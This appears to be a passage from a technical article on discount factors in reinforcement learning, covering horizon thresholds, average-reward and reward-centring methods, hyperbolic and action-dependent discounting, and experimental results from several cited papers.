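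The growth is exponential because a chain of states can make ruin exponentially unlikely, and the necessary horizon grows in inverse proportion to the risk, as it did with the small risk at every step in the previous section. In a deterministic task, where each action has only one possible outcome, such a chain is impossible, and the bounds are lower.

| Transitions | Goal | Horizon that always suffices | Horizon that some tasks need |
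|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Highest average reward | 8Wn³ | about Wn |
| Deterministic | Blackwell optimality | about exp(c√n · log n), for fixed W | W · exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)) |
| Random | Either | 1 + 4W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) | about (2W−1) · M^(n−1) |

In the table, c is a positive constant that differs between entries. Allamigeon and colleagues attribute 8Wn³ to Zwick and Paterson, and the estimate of Wn follows from Denis's example. Allamigeon and colleagues' introduction gives exp(c√n · log n) as the worst order of earlier upper bounds without limiting it to deterministic tasks. That bound can't hold for tasks with random transitions, because their own example of one exceeds it.

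The two deterministic rows differ in whether average reward is at stake. The tasks that need a horizon longer than any power of n have a loop of gains and losses that adds up to exactly zero. The agent can go round the loop or stay where it is, and both give an average reward of 0, so it needs the extreme horizon only to choose the option with the better timing. A horizon of 8Wn³ is always enough to avoid a choice that lowers average reward in a deterministic task. With random transitions, the agent can need an exponentially long horizon even to avoid such a choice, as it does to reject the machine's fast setting, which lowers the average from 0 to −1.

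### Why an agent can't calculate its own threshold

Someone who knows all the rewards and probabilities can use these bounds. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a discounted task can be solved as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The time this takes grows with the number of digits in the horizon, not with the horizon itself, so even a bound of 10²⁰⁰ is manageable in a small task. But a learning agent has only a sample of experience and doesn't know n, W or M.

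More data doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a robot earns an extra 0.1 per step by taking a shortcut, and has taken it 10,000 times without harm. If the shortcut is safe, taking it is the right choice at every γ. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, the robot should refuse it, but will do so only if its horizon is longer than 100,000 steps. The robot's experience is almost equally likely in both cases, since even the dangerous shortcut has a 99 per cent chance of causing no harm in 10,000 uses. The robot could estimate the probabilities from its data and use them to calculate a threshold for γ, but that threshold would be correct for the estimated task and could be wrong for the real one. If the robot estimated the risk as zero, the calculation would leave out the danger.

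Naik and colleagues make the same point in terms of delay. How far ahead an agent must look depends on how long its actions take to have consequences, and the agent doesn't know this before it has seen them. In Denis's example, the agent would have to know the distance H to a reward it may never have reached. The range of suitable discount factors, from ε^(1/H) to 1, narrows towards zero width as H grows, so a search over a fixed list of values will fail once H is large enough.

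Denis adds that knowing the threshold wouldn't be enough. Just above it, the best policy and its rival have almost the same value, so a small estimation error can still lead the agent to choose the rival, which may have a lower average reward. Denis labels the paper a work in progress, but this point follows from the two values being equal at the threshold. A designer can leave a wide margin by setting γ very close to 1, but this makes learning harder.

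### When no policy is best in every state

So far, the agent could choose its action in each state separately. Large systems can't store a separate choice for every state, so they use function approximation, in which a neural network or another formula with relatively few adjustable numbers produces the actions. Such a formula can represent only some of the possible policies. Naik and colleagues argue that under this restriction, discounted learning no longer has a well-defined goal in a continuing task.

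By the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can choose from all policies, but may not exist when it can choose from only some of them.

In an invented example, a robot moves back and forth between rooms A and B, which look identical to its camera, so it has to press the same button in both. The left button gives a reward of 5 in room A and 0 in room B. The right button gives a reward of 0 in room A and 6 in room B. The values at γ = 0.8 are as follows.

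| Policy | Value from room A | Value from room B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 13.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| Always right | 13.3 | 16.7 | 3.0 |

Always pressing left is better from room A, but always pressing right is better from room B, so comparing values state by state doesn't rank these two policies. It gives only a partial order, whereas an optimisation problem needs a single number for each policy so that any two can be compared. This is what Naik and colleagues mean when they say that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimisation problem.

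One way to get a single number is to average a policy's values over the states, weighting each state by the share of time d(s) that the agent spends there in the long run. The result is the identity that came up in the two-choice problem:

(1−γ) Σ d(s)V(s) = average reward

This holds because, if the starting state is drawn at random in proportion to d(s), the agent's probability of being in each state stays the same at every later step. The expected reward at each step is therefore the average reward, and the expected discounted sum is the average reward times 1 + γ + γ² + …, or the average reward divided by 1−γ. In the two rooms, always pressing left has a mean value of 12.5, and multiplying by 1−γ, which is 0.2, gives an average reward of 2.5. Always pressing right has a mean value of 15 and an average reward of 3.

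This number ranks all policies, but the ranking is the same at every γ, so maximizing the number is equivalent to maximizing average reward.

A discounted algorithm may still fail to maximise average reward, as the two-choice problem showed. Greedy algorithms such as Q-learning take the action with the highest estimated value in the current state. Changing the action also changes how much time the agent spends in each state, and a greedy choice doesn't account for this.

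The same omission occurs in methods that adjust a policy gradually. Dewanto and Gallagher write the gradient of average reward, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest, as the sum of two parts. The first depends on the discounted values of the actions, and the second on how changing the policy affects the time spent in each state. Practical methods usually leave out the second part because it is hard to calculate. That part disappears as γ approaches 1, so leaving it out does little harm when γ is close to 1, but at lower values the omission can change the policy in the wrong direction.

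We can rank all policies, including those that a network can represent, without averaging over time if we compare their discounted values from a fixed starting state or a fixed distribution of starting states. γ then keeps its meaning. Naik and colleagues object that this objective gives too much weight to the beginning of the agent's life. In a continuing task, the agent may never return to its starting state, and the states it meets later may be nothing like it.

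Their answer shows that the objective is a poor one for most continuing tasks, not that it is undefined. At γ = 0.8, the best policy for a robot that starts in room A is always to press left, which earns 2.5 per step when 3 is available, while the best policy from room B is always to press right. It makes little sense for the starting room to determine how the robot behaves for years. But if γ reflects a real chance of shutdown at every step, the robot runs for only five steps on average, and where it starts should affect the choice. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its argument supports. The objection applies to discounts that designers choose for convenience in tasks that really do continue.

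Letting γ approach 1 doesn't avoid the problem. If we take the limit of (1−γ)V for each policy and then pick the best policy, we are maximising average reward. A discounted algorithm has to fix γ before it looks for the best policy, so we still need to choose γ above the unknown threshold.

### What average reward ignores

Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward directly in continuing tasks. This removes the need to choose a horizon, but anything gained or lost in a finite time has no effect on the average. If an agent causes a disaster that reduces its total reward by a billion and then works normally, its average reward is the same as if the disaster had never happened.

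If the warehouse robot always takes care, its average reward is 1. If it hurries on one step in a billion, it will run for about 10 billion steps and deliver about 10 billion parcels before it breaks, but its average reward is 0, the same as for a robot that hurries from the start and breaks after ten steps. A tiny change in the policy therefore moves the average from 1 to 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make gradient methods inefficient, since these methods improve a policy by small changes.

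Blackwell optimality uses finite gains and losses only to choose between policies with the same average reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy will therefore incur any finite loss to get a permanent rise in average reward, however small the rise. In the original version of the eleven-state example, where the agent minimises costs, the Blackwell-optimal policy loses 1 on each attempt to reach a state where it then gains 1 per step for ever. Reaching that state takes 10 billion attempts on average, so a designer who expects to run the system for a year would not want the agent to try.

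## Why not simply set the discount factor close to 1?

Every finite task has a threshold for γ above which discounting does no harm, but a learning agent can't calculate it. A value like 0.9999 may exceed the threshold, but raising γ also makes the task slower and harder to learn from experience. The agent may therefore end up with a worse policy, even when we judge it by undiscounted reward.

### What a longer horizon costs

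Each pass through the Bellman equation is only guaranteed to shrink errors by a factor of γ. Cutting an error to 1 per cent of its original size can therefore take 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999, the same as the number of steps that hold 99 per cent of the weight.

Mistakes also build up. Suppose a neural network can't reproduce the right-hand side of the Bellman equation exactly, so that each pass adds an error of up to ε. The next pass multiplies the old error by γ and adds a new one, so in the worst case the total is

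ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

The agent chooses actions using these values, so if they are too high for one action and too low for another, it can choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to 2γε/(1−γ). If it makes such a mistake at every step, its discounted return falls by up to 2γε/(1−γ)². Multiplying this loss by 1−γ puts it on the scale of a single reward. For ε = 0.01, the scaled loss can reach 0.18 at γ = 0.9, 1.98 at γ = 0.99 and about 20 at γ = 0.999.

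Petrik and Scherrer show in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* that such bounds are far too pessimistic when γ is close to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step, so bounds of 1.98 and 20 are uninformative. At γ = 0.999, the bound can overstate the true error by a factor of up to 1,000. The bounds show the direction of the risk but not the size of the loss.

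Noisy rewards further increase the amount of experience an agent needs when γ is close to 1. If each reward has a random part with variance σ², independent from step to step, the discounted return has a variance of σ²/(1−γ²). This is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9, 50σ² at γ = 0.99 and 500σ² at γ = 0.999. With each extra nine in γ, the agent needs about ten times as many sample runs to estimate the expected return with the same precision, and each run must be about ten times as long before the remaining rewards stop mattering, so it needs about a hundred times as much experience in total. Q-learning can update before a run ends because it uses its own estimate of the next state's value, but the known bounds on how much experience it needs also contain powers of 1/(1−γ), as Naik, Wan and colleagues note in *Reward Centering* (2024).

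### A large number that doesn't help the agent choose

The previous section split a policy's value into three terms: its average reward divided by 1−γ, a term that depends on the state, and a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. This split also explains much of the difficulty neural networks have with a high γ.

Naik and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring. The agent moves from A to B to C and back to A. It earns 3 for the move from A to B and nothing for the others, so its average reward is 1 per move.

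| γ | Common part, 1/(1−γ) | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | What remains for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

An agent choosing between these states would need only the differences between their values. As γ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the gap between A and B stays close to 2, while the common part grows from 5 to 100. Suppose a network's estimates are off by 1 per cent of the common part. At γ = 0.8 the error is 0.05, which hardly matters. At γ = 0.99 it is 1, half the gap between the best and the worst state, and at γ = 0.999 it is 10, five times the gap.

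The agent also has to learn the common part before its estimates are accurate, usually starting from zero and separately for each state. Naik and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent to accept or reject jobs arriving at a set of servers. Its learned values had magnitudes of about 27 at γ = 0.9, 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999. If the average reward had stayed the same, the last figure should have been near 2,700, which suggests the agent was still learning the common part when training ended.

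### When a lower discount factor gives a better policy

If estimation errors grow quickly with γ, an agent may do better by ignoring some of the future its designer cares about. Petrik and Scherrer demonstrated this in 2008 with an agent trained to play Tetris. A removed line counts the same no matter when the agent removes it, so the natural discount factor is 1. Trained with γ = 1, the agent removed about 4,000 lines per game. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88, it removed a little over 20,000, although its effective horizon was only six to eight steps.

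Their explanation divides the loss into two parts. Let γ be the discount factor the designer cares about and β the lower one used in training. Ignoring part of the future costs at most

(γ−β) / ((1−β)(1−γ)) · r_max

and errors in the estimated values cost at most

2β/(1−β)³ · ε · r_max

where ε is now the error of one pass as a share of the largest possible value. The power is 3 because larger values also lead to larger errors in each pass. Lowering β increases the first loss and reduces the second. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the sum of the two bounds is smallest when β is about 0.8.

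Petrik and Scherrer don't think the bounds fully explain the Tetris result, because the bounds are loose. They add that rewards in Tetris are rare while estimation errors arise at every step, so lowering γ reduces the errors by more than it distorts the values.

Jiang and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that an agent planning with a model estimated from little data can find a better policy by using a discount factor lower than the designer's, and that the best discount factor rises as the data grow. Amit and colleagues proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that, for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages the learner from fitting its data too closely.

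None of this makes a short horizon safe. A short horizon helps in Tetris because the agent can recognise a good position from what happens over the next few moves. In the delayed catastrophe example, where the disaster is 100 steps away, the ruinous option is optimal at γ = 0.85, even if the agent's estimates are perfectly accurate.

### How four algorithms fared at 0.99 and 0.999

The most direct recent evidence on neural networks comes from *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025). They tested four widely used algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 simulated robot tasks without a time limit. In five tasks the robot was never reset, in five the simulator reset it after a fall or a similar failure, and in five the agent decided when to reset. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run. They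 then compared how much the average reward over the last 10,000 steps exceeded that of a random policy at γ = 0.99 and at γ = 0.999.

The higher discount factor gave a lower average reward in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, though some of the differences were below 1 per cent. The largest consistent drop was on Humanoid, where a two-legged robot must move forward as fast as it can. In the version that resets after a fall, the margin over random actions shrank by 42 to 75 per cent, depending on the algorithm.

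The results were mostly the opposite on Swimmer, in which a jointed robot moves through a fluid. The margin rose about eightfold for TD3 and SAC and by 68 per cent for PPO, but fell by 89 per cent for DDPG. The eightfold gains are partly due to a low starting point, since none of the algorithms had reliably learned to swim well. But *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) also found that the usual discount factor of 0.99 is too low for this task. In 30 runs at each of several discount factors, SAC did poorly at 0.99 and could solve the task only after careful tuning.

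So no single discount factor suits every task, even within one set of simulated robots. Performance dropped on Humanoid because the algorithms failed to find a policy as good as the one they had found at γ = 0.99, which doesn't mean that looking further ahead is the wrong goal there. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their settings, mostly standard for episodic tasks, may not be ideal for continuing ones.

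In another experiment, they tested the effect of the common part on its own by adding 100 to every reward. This changes neither the horizon nor the ranking of policies in a continuing task, but at γ = 0.99 it adds 10,000 to the value of every state. Performance collapsed on almost every task, and DDPG, TD3 and SAC ended up worse than random on Humanoid with resets.

### Subtracting the average reward

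If the common part causes the problem, we can remove it. Reward centring keeps a running estimate R̄ of the average reward and subtracts it from every reward before the agent learns from that reward. For an agent learning the value function of a fixed policy, each step goes as follows.

1. The agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives the reward r.
2. It calculates the error δ = (r − R̄) + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the centred reward plus the discounted value of the next state, less the old estimate.
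3. It adjusts the value by adding αδ to V(s).
4. It adjusts R̄, either towards the reward it has just received or by adding a small multiple of δ.

In the ring of three states, R̄ settles at 1, and subtracting it changes the rewards from 3, 0 and 0 to 2, −1 and −1. At γ = 0.99, the agent then has to learn the values 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01 instead of three numbers around 100.

The choice between the two ways of adjusting R̄ matters when the agent learns about one policy while following another. A running average of the rewards estimates the average reward of the policy the agent follows, including its exploration. In one test, Naik and colleagues had an agent evaluate a policy with an average reward of 0.25 while it followed one that earned more. The running average settled at about 0.5, while the method based on δ came much closer to 0.25. If R̄ is wrong by k, every value keeps an offset of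 k/(1−γ).

Subtracting the same number from every reward lowers all values equally, so centring doesn't change which policy is best at a given γ. The warehouse robot at γ = 0.9 will still hurry. Centring helps with reckless actions only indirectly, by making it easier to train an agent at a higher γ.

In the server task, Naik and colleagues found that ordinary Q-learning got worse as γ approached 1, but centred Q-learning did not. The values learned by centred Q-learning also stayed below 1 at every setting. Wan and colleagues then tried centring on their larger tasks. Their results for Humanoid with resets are below.

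| Algorithm | Change from γ = 0.99 to 0.999, without centring | The same change, with centring |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −75% | −3% |
| TD3 | −53% | −13% |
| SAC | −68% | −9% |
| PPO | −42% | −7% |

Most of the drop disappears, so the common part probably caused most of it. Centring helped much less on some of the tasks that never reset the robot. When a humanoid robot had to stand up from lying down, SAC's margin fell by 51 per cent with centring and 56 per cent without. Wan and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon makes things worse in tasks that the algorithms can't solve even at γ = 0.99. They conclude that γ may still need tuning on complex tasks, although centring had seemed to remove the long-term harm of a high γ in smaller tests by Naik and colleagues.

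In a separate comparison after 1 million steps, centring improved the average reward for all four algorithms. The mean improvement across the 15 tasks ranged from 9 per cent for PPO to 158 per cent for SAC, but nearly all of SAC's gain came from Swimmer, and without that task its mean improvement was 7 per cent. The comparison also somewhat favours centring, because Wan and colleagues report the best setting for each method and tried several times as many settings for the centred versions. But Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, also found that SAC with centred rewards was less sensitive to γ than ordinary SAC, particularly when γ was close to 1.

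Centring is only suitable for continuing tasks. Suppose a robot loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal and the episode ends. The average reward is −1, so centring makes every reward 0, and the robot no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

### Removing the discount factor

Average-reward algorithms set γ to exactly 1 in the update above. Wan and colleagues included this setting in their tests of centring. On Humanoid with resets, all four algorithms came within 10 per cent of their results at γ = 0.99.

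Without discounting, the Bellman equation no longer has a unique solution. If we add 5 to the value of every state, V(s) and V(s′) both rise by 5 and δ doesn't change. Repeated updates would shrink this extra 5 towards zero if γ were below 1, but with γ = 1 nothing removes it, so the learned values can drift up or down together.

*Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) restores a unique solution by requiring the values to average zero over the states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one. The method is a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, the family of algorithms that learn from errors like δ. Enforcing the zero-average condition without bias requires multiplying two independent estimates, so the method uses two separate runs of the same policy.

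The benefit is that the agent needs less data. Tian and colleagues describe each task by a condition number, which is close to 0 when the values are hard to estimate from data. In most earlier results for average reward, the amount of data needed grows with the fourth power of this number's inverse, while for discounted learning and the new method it grows with the square. If the condition number is 0.1, these factors are 10,000 and 100.

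This narrows a gap in the theory more than it solves the practical problem. The condition number is defined differently for the two kinds of learning, so methods with the same power don't necessarily learn equally fast. Two independent runs are easy to arrange in a simulator but not for a single robot at work, and a version that needs only one run depends on the fourth power again in common cases. The method evaluates a fixed policy and doesn't look for a better one, and Tian and colleagues tested it on 15 small tasks, using a table of values.

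An earlier paper, Zhang and Ross's *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021), deals with finding good policies using neural networks. It starts from TRPO, a discounted algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. TRPO's theory guarantees an improvement of at least the expected gain minus a penalty for the size of the change. The penalty contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², so even after multiplying by 1−γ it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the theory no longer guarantees any improvement. Zhang and Ross derive a new guarantee whose penalty depends on how many steps the agent typically needs to get from one state to another. They report that their algorithm clearly beat TRPO on the hardest simulated robot tasks.

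Adamczyk and colleagues did the same for SAC, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. Their version subtracts a learned average reward instead of discounting. It also keeps the values from drifting by always subtracting the estimated value of one fixed state and action. In 20 runs on each of six robot tasks, it learned faster and ended with better results than three earlier average-reward algorithms. According to a supplement, it also beat ordinary SAC on the tasks tested.

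Average-reward algorithms still depend on how quickly actions have consequences. Adamczyk and colleagues explain that a discounting agent's horizon must be longer than the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the agent's starting point no longer affects where it is likely to be. Nobody has to guess this number for an average-reward agent, but when the mixing time is long, the agent still has to gather enough experience to learn what its actions lead to. The number of steps between states in Zhang and Ross's guarantee measures the same difficulty.

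Removing the discount factor also makes the reward function more important. Farrahi and Mahmood trained their version of SAC on Hopper, a one-legged robot that the simulator stands up again after a fall. In most runs it earned a higher average reward than ordinary SAC, but the way to maximise average reward in this task is to repeatedly dive forward, fall and be reset, because diving is faster than hopping. When they removed a constant reward for staying up and subtracted 500 from the reward for each fall, it hopped as well as ordinary SAC. Someone has to set a penalty for falling in a continuing task because a fall no longer ends the episode, which in the original episodic task made the agent lose all its later rewards.

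### Raising the discount factor during training

A designer can also start with a short horizon, while the estimates are poor, and lengthen it later. But with ordinary values, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the common part ten times larger, and the agent has to relearn it. Naik and colleagues point out that a centred agent can compute the new common part immediately by dividing R̄ by the new 1−γ, while the centred values barely change.

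OpenAI raised the discount factor during training well before that, in OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. According to its 2018 announcement, γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997. This lengthened the effective horizon from 500 steps to about 3,300. At about 7.5 actions per second, the horizon grew from 67 seconds of play to just over seven minutes. The half-life of a reward's weight rose from 46 seconds to about five minutes.

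The system played about 180 years' worth of games against itself every day, a scale few other projects could match. Even so, its final horizon was much shorter than a typical 45-minute game. With the final γ, a reward for winning had only about 0.2 per cent of its full weight at the first move of such a game. With the original γ of 0.998, it would have had less than three billionths of a billionth of its full weight.

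## Can distant harm be made to count in other ways?

At γ = 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps away has a weight of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. If an agent earns 1 extra unit of reward per step until a catastrophe at that distance, the loss must be at least about 2.3 million to deter it. Instead of raising γ or removing the discount, a designer can change the discount's shape, make it depend on the agent's actions, or measure danger separately from reward.

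### Discounting for an unknown risk

A constant γ suits an agent whose task has a known, constant chance of ending at every step. Suppose that the chance is constant but nobody knows how large it is. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, work out the consequences, following a 1998 derivation by Sozou. They describe the risk by a hazard rate λ, which makes the probability of surviving t steps e^(−λt). If λ is known, this is ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If it isn't, the agent has to average over the values it thinks possible. Suppose their probability density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k and makes small hazards likelier than large ones. The average is

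∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

with the integral running from 0 to infinity. This is hyperbolic discounting. Its weights fall more and more slowly because survival is evidence of a low hazard. With k = 0.01, the expected hazard is 1 per cent per step at the start, but only about 0.09 per cent for an agent that has survived 1,000 steps.

| Steps ahead | γ = 0.99 | 1/(1+0.01t) | 1/(1+0.01t)² |
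|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.091 | 0.0083 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0099 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose a task ends after 1,000 steps, and the ruinous option gives 1 more reward per step than the careful one but reduces the reward by L at the end. Without discounting, the agent avoids the ruinous option if L is above 1,000. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.01, it does so only if L is above about 2,600.

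The designer has to choose k and the shape of the belief about the hazard. If all hazards between 0 and 2 per cent are equally likely, the mean is still 1 per cent, but the weight at 1,000 steps is 0.05 instead of 0.09. The derivation also assumes that the hazard doesn't depend on what the agent does. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can lead the agent into danger, as happens when the agent causes the catastrophe itself. Hyperbolic discounting is as artificial as a γ chosen for convenience unless the task also has an unknown outside hazard.

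In a continuing task, hyperbolic discounting also brings back the infinite sums that discounting was meant to prevent. The first T weights add up to roughly (1/k) · ln(1+kT), which grows without limit. Fedus and colleagues avoid this by considering only tasks that end.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, instead require weights with a finite sum for tasks that never end, such as 1/(1+kt)^b with b greater than 1. At b = 2, the loss 1,000 steps away has about 190 times the weight it has at γ = 0.99. But the ratio of each weight to the one before it still approaches 1, so each pass through the Bellman equation no longer shrinks errors by a fixed factor. To fix this, Moghimi and colleagues cap the ratio below 1, so exponential discounting takes over after a certain time.

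### Plans that the agent doesn't keep

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if an agent always measures delays from the present, only a constant discount factor keeps its preferences consistent over time. Suppose an agent that uses hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.01 expects to be offered a gain of 1 that brings a loss of 5 a thousand steps later. When the offer is still 1,000 steps away, it is worth 1/11 − 5/21 = −0.15, so the agent plans to refuse. When the offer comes, it is worth 1 − 5/11 = 0.55, so the agent accepts. The agent switches from planning to refuse to planning to accept 150 steps before the offer.

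The unknown hazard doesn't justify this reversal. An agent that has survived 1,000 steps should expect a lower hazard than it did at the start, and updating its belief means replacing k with k/(1+1,000k), or about 0.0009. A loss another 1,000 steps ahead then has a weight of 0.52, and the agent refuses the offer as planned. The reversal happens only because the agent uses the original k at every step.

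Moghimi and colleagues avoid such reversals by fixing the weights at the start of the task. If d_t is the weight of step t, the values then satisfy

Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + (d_{t+1}/d_t) · E[ max_b Q_{t+1}(s′,b) ]

where E is the average over next states s′. The agent needs a clock, because the best action can now depend on the time as well as the state. With k = 0.01, the ratio d_{t+1}/d_t has reached 0.9991 by step 1,000, so the agent faces the same learning problems as one with a γ close to 1.

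In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues accept that preferences may change and treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game. In their example, the agent chooses between a reward of 100 at step 3 and one of 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, so the rewards are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it prefers to wait. At step 1 its discount factor is 0.75, so they are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and it prefers the smaller reward. In their proposed solution, each player makes its best choice given what the later players will do. Such a solution always exists, but Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether one can begin with a given action takes exponential time in the worst case. With a constant discount factor, finding an optimal policy takes only polynomial time.

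### What the experiments tested

Fedus and colleagues built their hyperbolic agent from ordinary Q-learning. The hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of exponential curves, so a network can learn values for several discount factors at once and combine them.

They first tested this on a choice between paths, where path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. In each test the agent faced an unknown hazard, with a mean of 0.05. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, while estimates using a single discount factor had errors from 0.57 to 2.8. The hyperbolic agent was using the correct k, but with k at half its true value, its error was 0.81. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent did only slightly better than one with γ = 0.975, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266.

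On Atari video games, the hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong agent based on Q-learning, in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned the same set of values and chose actions using a single ordinary discount factor did about as well. The gain therefore seems to have come from learning values for several horizons at once, which helps the network represent the game.

The Atari experiments also provide little evidence about distant harm. The agent used k = 0.01 and discount factors no larger than 0.99. An average of exponential curves can't fall more slowly than the slowest of them, so a reward 1,000 steps ahead had at most 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the weight of a present one, the same as in ordinary discounting at 0.99. In the exact hyperbolic curve, two thirds of the weight at 1,000 steps comes from discount factors above 0.999. To include that weight, an agent has to learn values at those factors,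 with all the difficulties described in the previous section.

Moghimi and colleagues point out that this agent is also inconsistent over time, because it restarts the hyperbolic curve at every step. Their consistent version did better in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. They ran each game only three times and trained for a fifth of the usual number of frames. The main comparison is between two hyperbolic agents, so it doesn't show that either is better than an agent with ordinary discounting.

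### Impatience and fear of risk

Moghimi and colleagues also separate an agent's impatience from its attitude to risk. Instead of the expected return, a risk-averse agent might maximise

−(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βG)]

where G is the discounted return and a larger β gives more influence to bad outcomes. In their example, an agent on a grid must commit itself to one of six targets. They compare γ = 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, and three attitudes to risk: neutral, mildly averse (β = 0.5) and strongly averse (β = 1.5). Each of the six combinations leads to a different choice.

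| Target | Step at which the reward arrives | Equally likely payoffs | Agent that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 or 0 | Neutral, hyperbolic |
| 2 | 3 | 70 or 0 | Neutral, exponential |
| 3 | 5 | 40 or 10 | Mildly averse, exponential |
| 4 | 7 | 20 for certain | Strongly averse, exponential |
| 5 | 9 | 70 or 20 | Mildly averse, hyperbolic |
| 6 | 11 | 40 or 30 | Strongly averse, hyperbolic |

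Under hyperbolic discounting, the risk-neutral agent chooses an earlier target and both risk-averse agents choose a later one. With k = 1, hyperbolic discounting penalises the first few steps of delay more than exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 does, and later steps less. The risk-neutral agent therefore takes the nearest gamble, while a risk-averse agent that has to wait for a safer payoff anyway loses little by waiting longer.

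Risk aversion does little about a distant catastrophe, because the agent applies it to returns that are already discounted. If the catastrophe is certain, there is no risk, so risk aversion doesn't change the choice. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing a million after 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, this counts as a loss of 0.43 for a risk-neutral agent and about 40 for one with risk aversion β = 1.5. Greater risk aversion can't raise it above 43, the discounted value of the whole loss.

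Caution also fades as the task goes on. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such measures, the agent eventually chooses as a risk-neutral agent would, because the remaining gains and losses, discounted back to the start, become too small for risk aversion to matter. The designer therefore has to consider the timing of the danger when choosing both the weights and β.

### A discount that depends on the action

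A single γ discounts every step by the same factor, whatever the agent does. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks whether rationality requires this, and derives a more general rule from seven axioms about preferences between prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy.

The first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory, which guarantee that a number U can represent how good each prospect is. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour from a given state. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans the same way just before and just after it acts. The seventh makes the influence of everything after step n shrink to zero as n grows.

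Dynamic consistency does most of the work. It means that the utilities before and after an action a in state s represent the same preferences over later plans. Two such scales can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so for every later policy Π,

U(s, a then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) · E[U(s′,Π)]

The reward is the shift in the zero point, and the discount factor Γ is the change of unit. The axioms don't require this change to be the same for every state and action, so Γ can vary.

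The discount factor can even exceed 1. In one of Pitis's examples, an agent walks along a cliff and tries to stay on the high path, but half the time it slips to a lower path with a utility of 80. Each attempt has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 1.2. The utility of trying is U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives U = 182.5. This is finite because the agent stays on the high path only half the time, so the coefficient of U on the right-hand side is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is less than 1. Earlier economists had ruled out factors above 1 by imagining an agent that repeats the same action for ever. Pitis replies that an agent needn't have preferences about sequences that can't occur.

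A designer could use this freedom to set Γ = 1 on every step between the ruinous choice and the catastrophe, and 0.99 elsewhere. In the delayed catastrophe with K = 1,000, the ruinous option is then worth 2,000 − L and the careful one 100, so a loss of more than 1,900 deters the agent. But the gains before the catastrophe now also count in full. If the catastrophe stops the rewards but causes no further loss, the ruinous option's value rises from 200 to 2,000, while the careful option's stays at 100.

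The designer also has to know which states lead to the catastrophe. A designer who knows this may find it simpler to leave γ alone and impose the penalty at the moment of choice. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the optimal utilities, and it leads to the same best policy. But calculating it requires the optimal utilities, and it can still rank inferior policies wrongly, which matters if the agent never finds the best one. In the cliff example, staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50 and staying on the middle path has a utility of 0, but the equivalent rewards at γ = 0.9 give them values of −30 and −20, which reverses their order.

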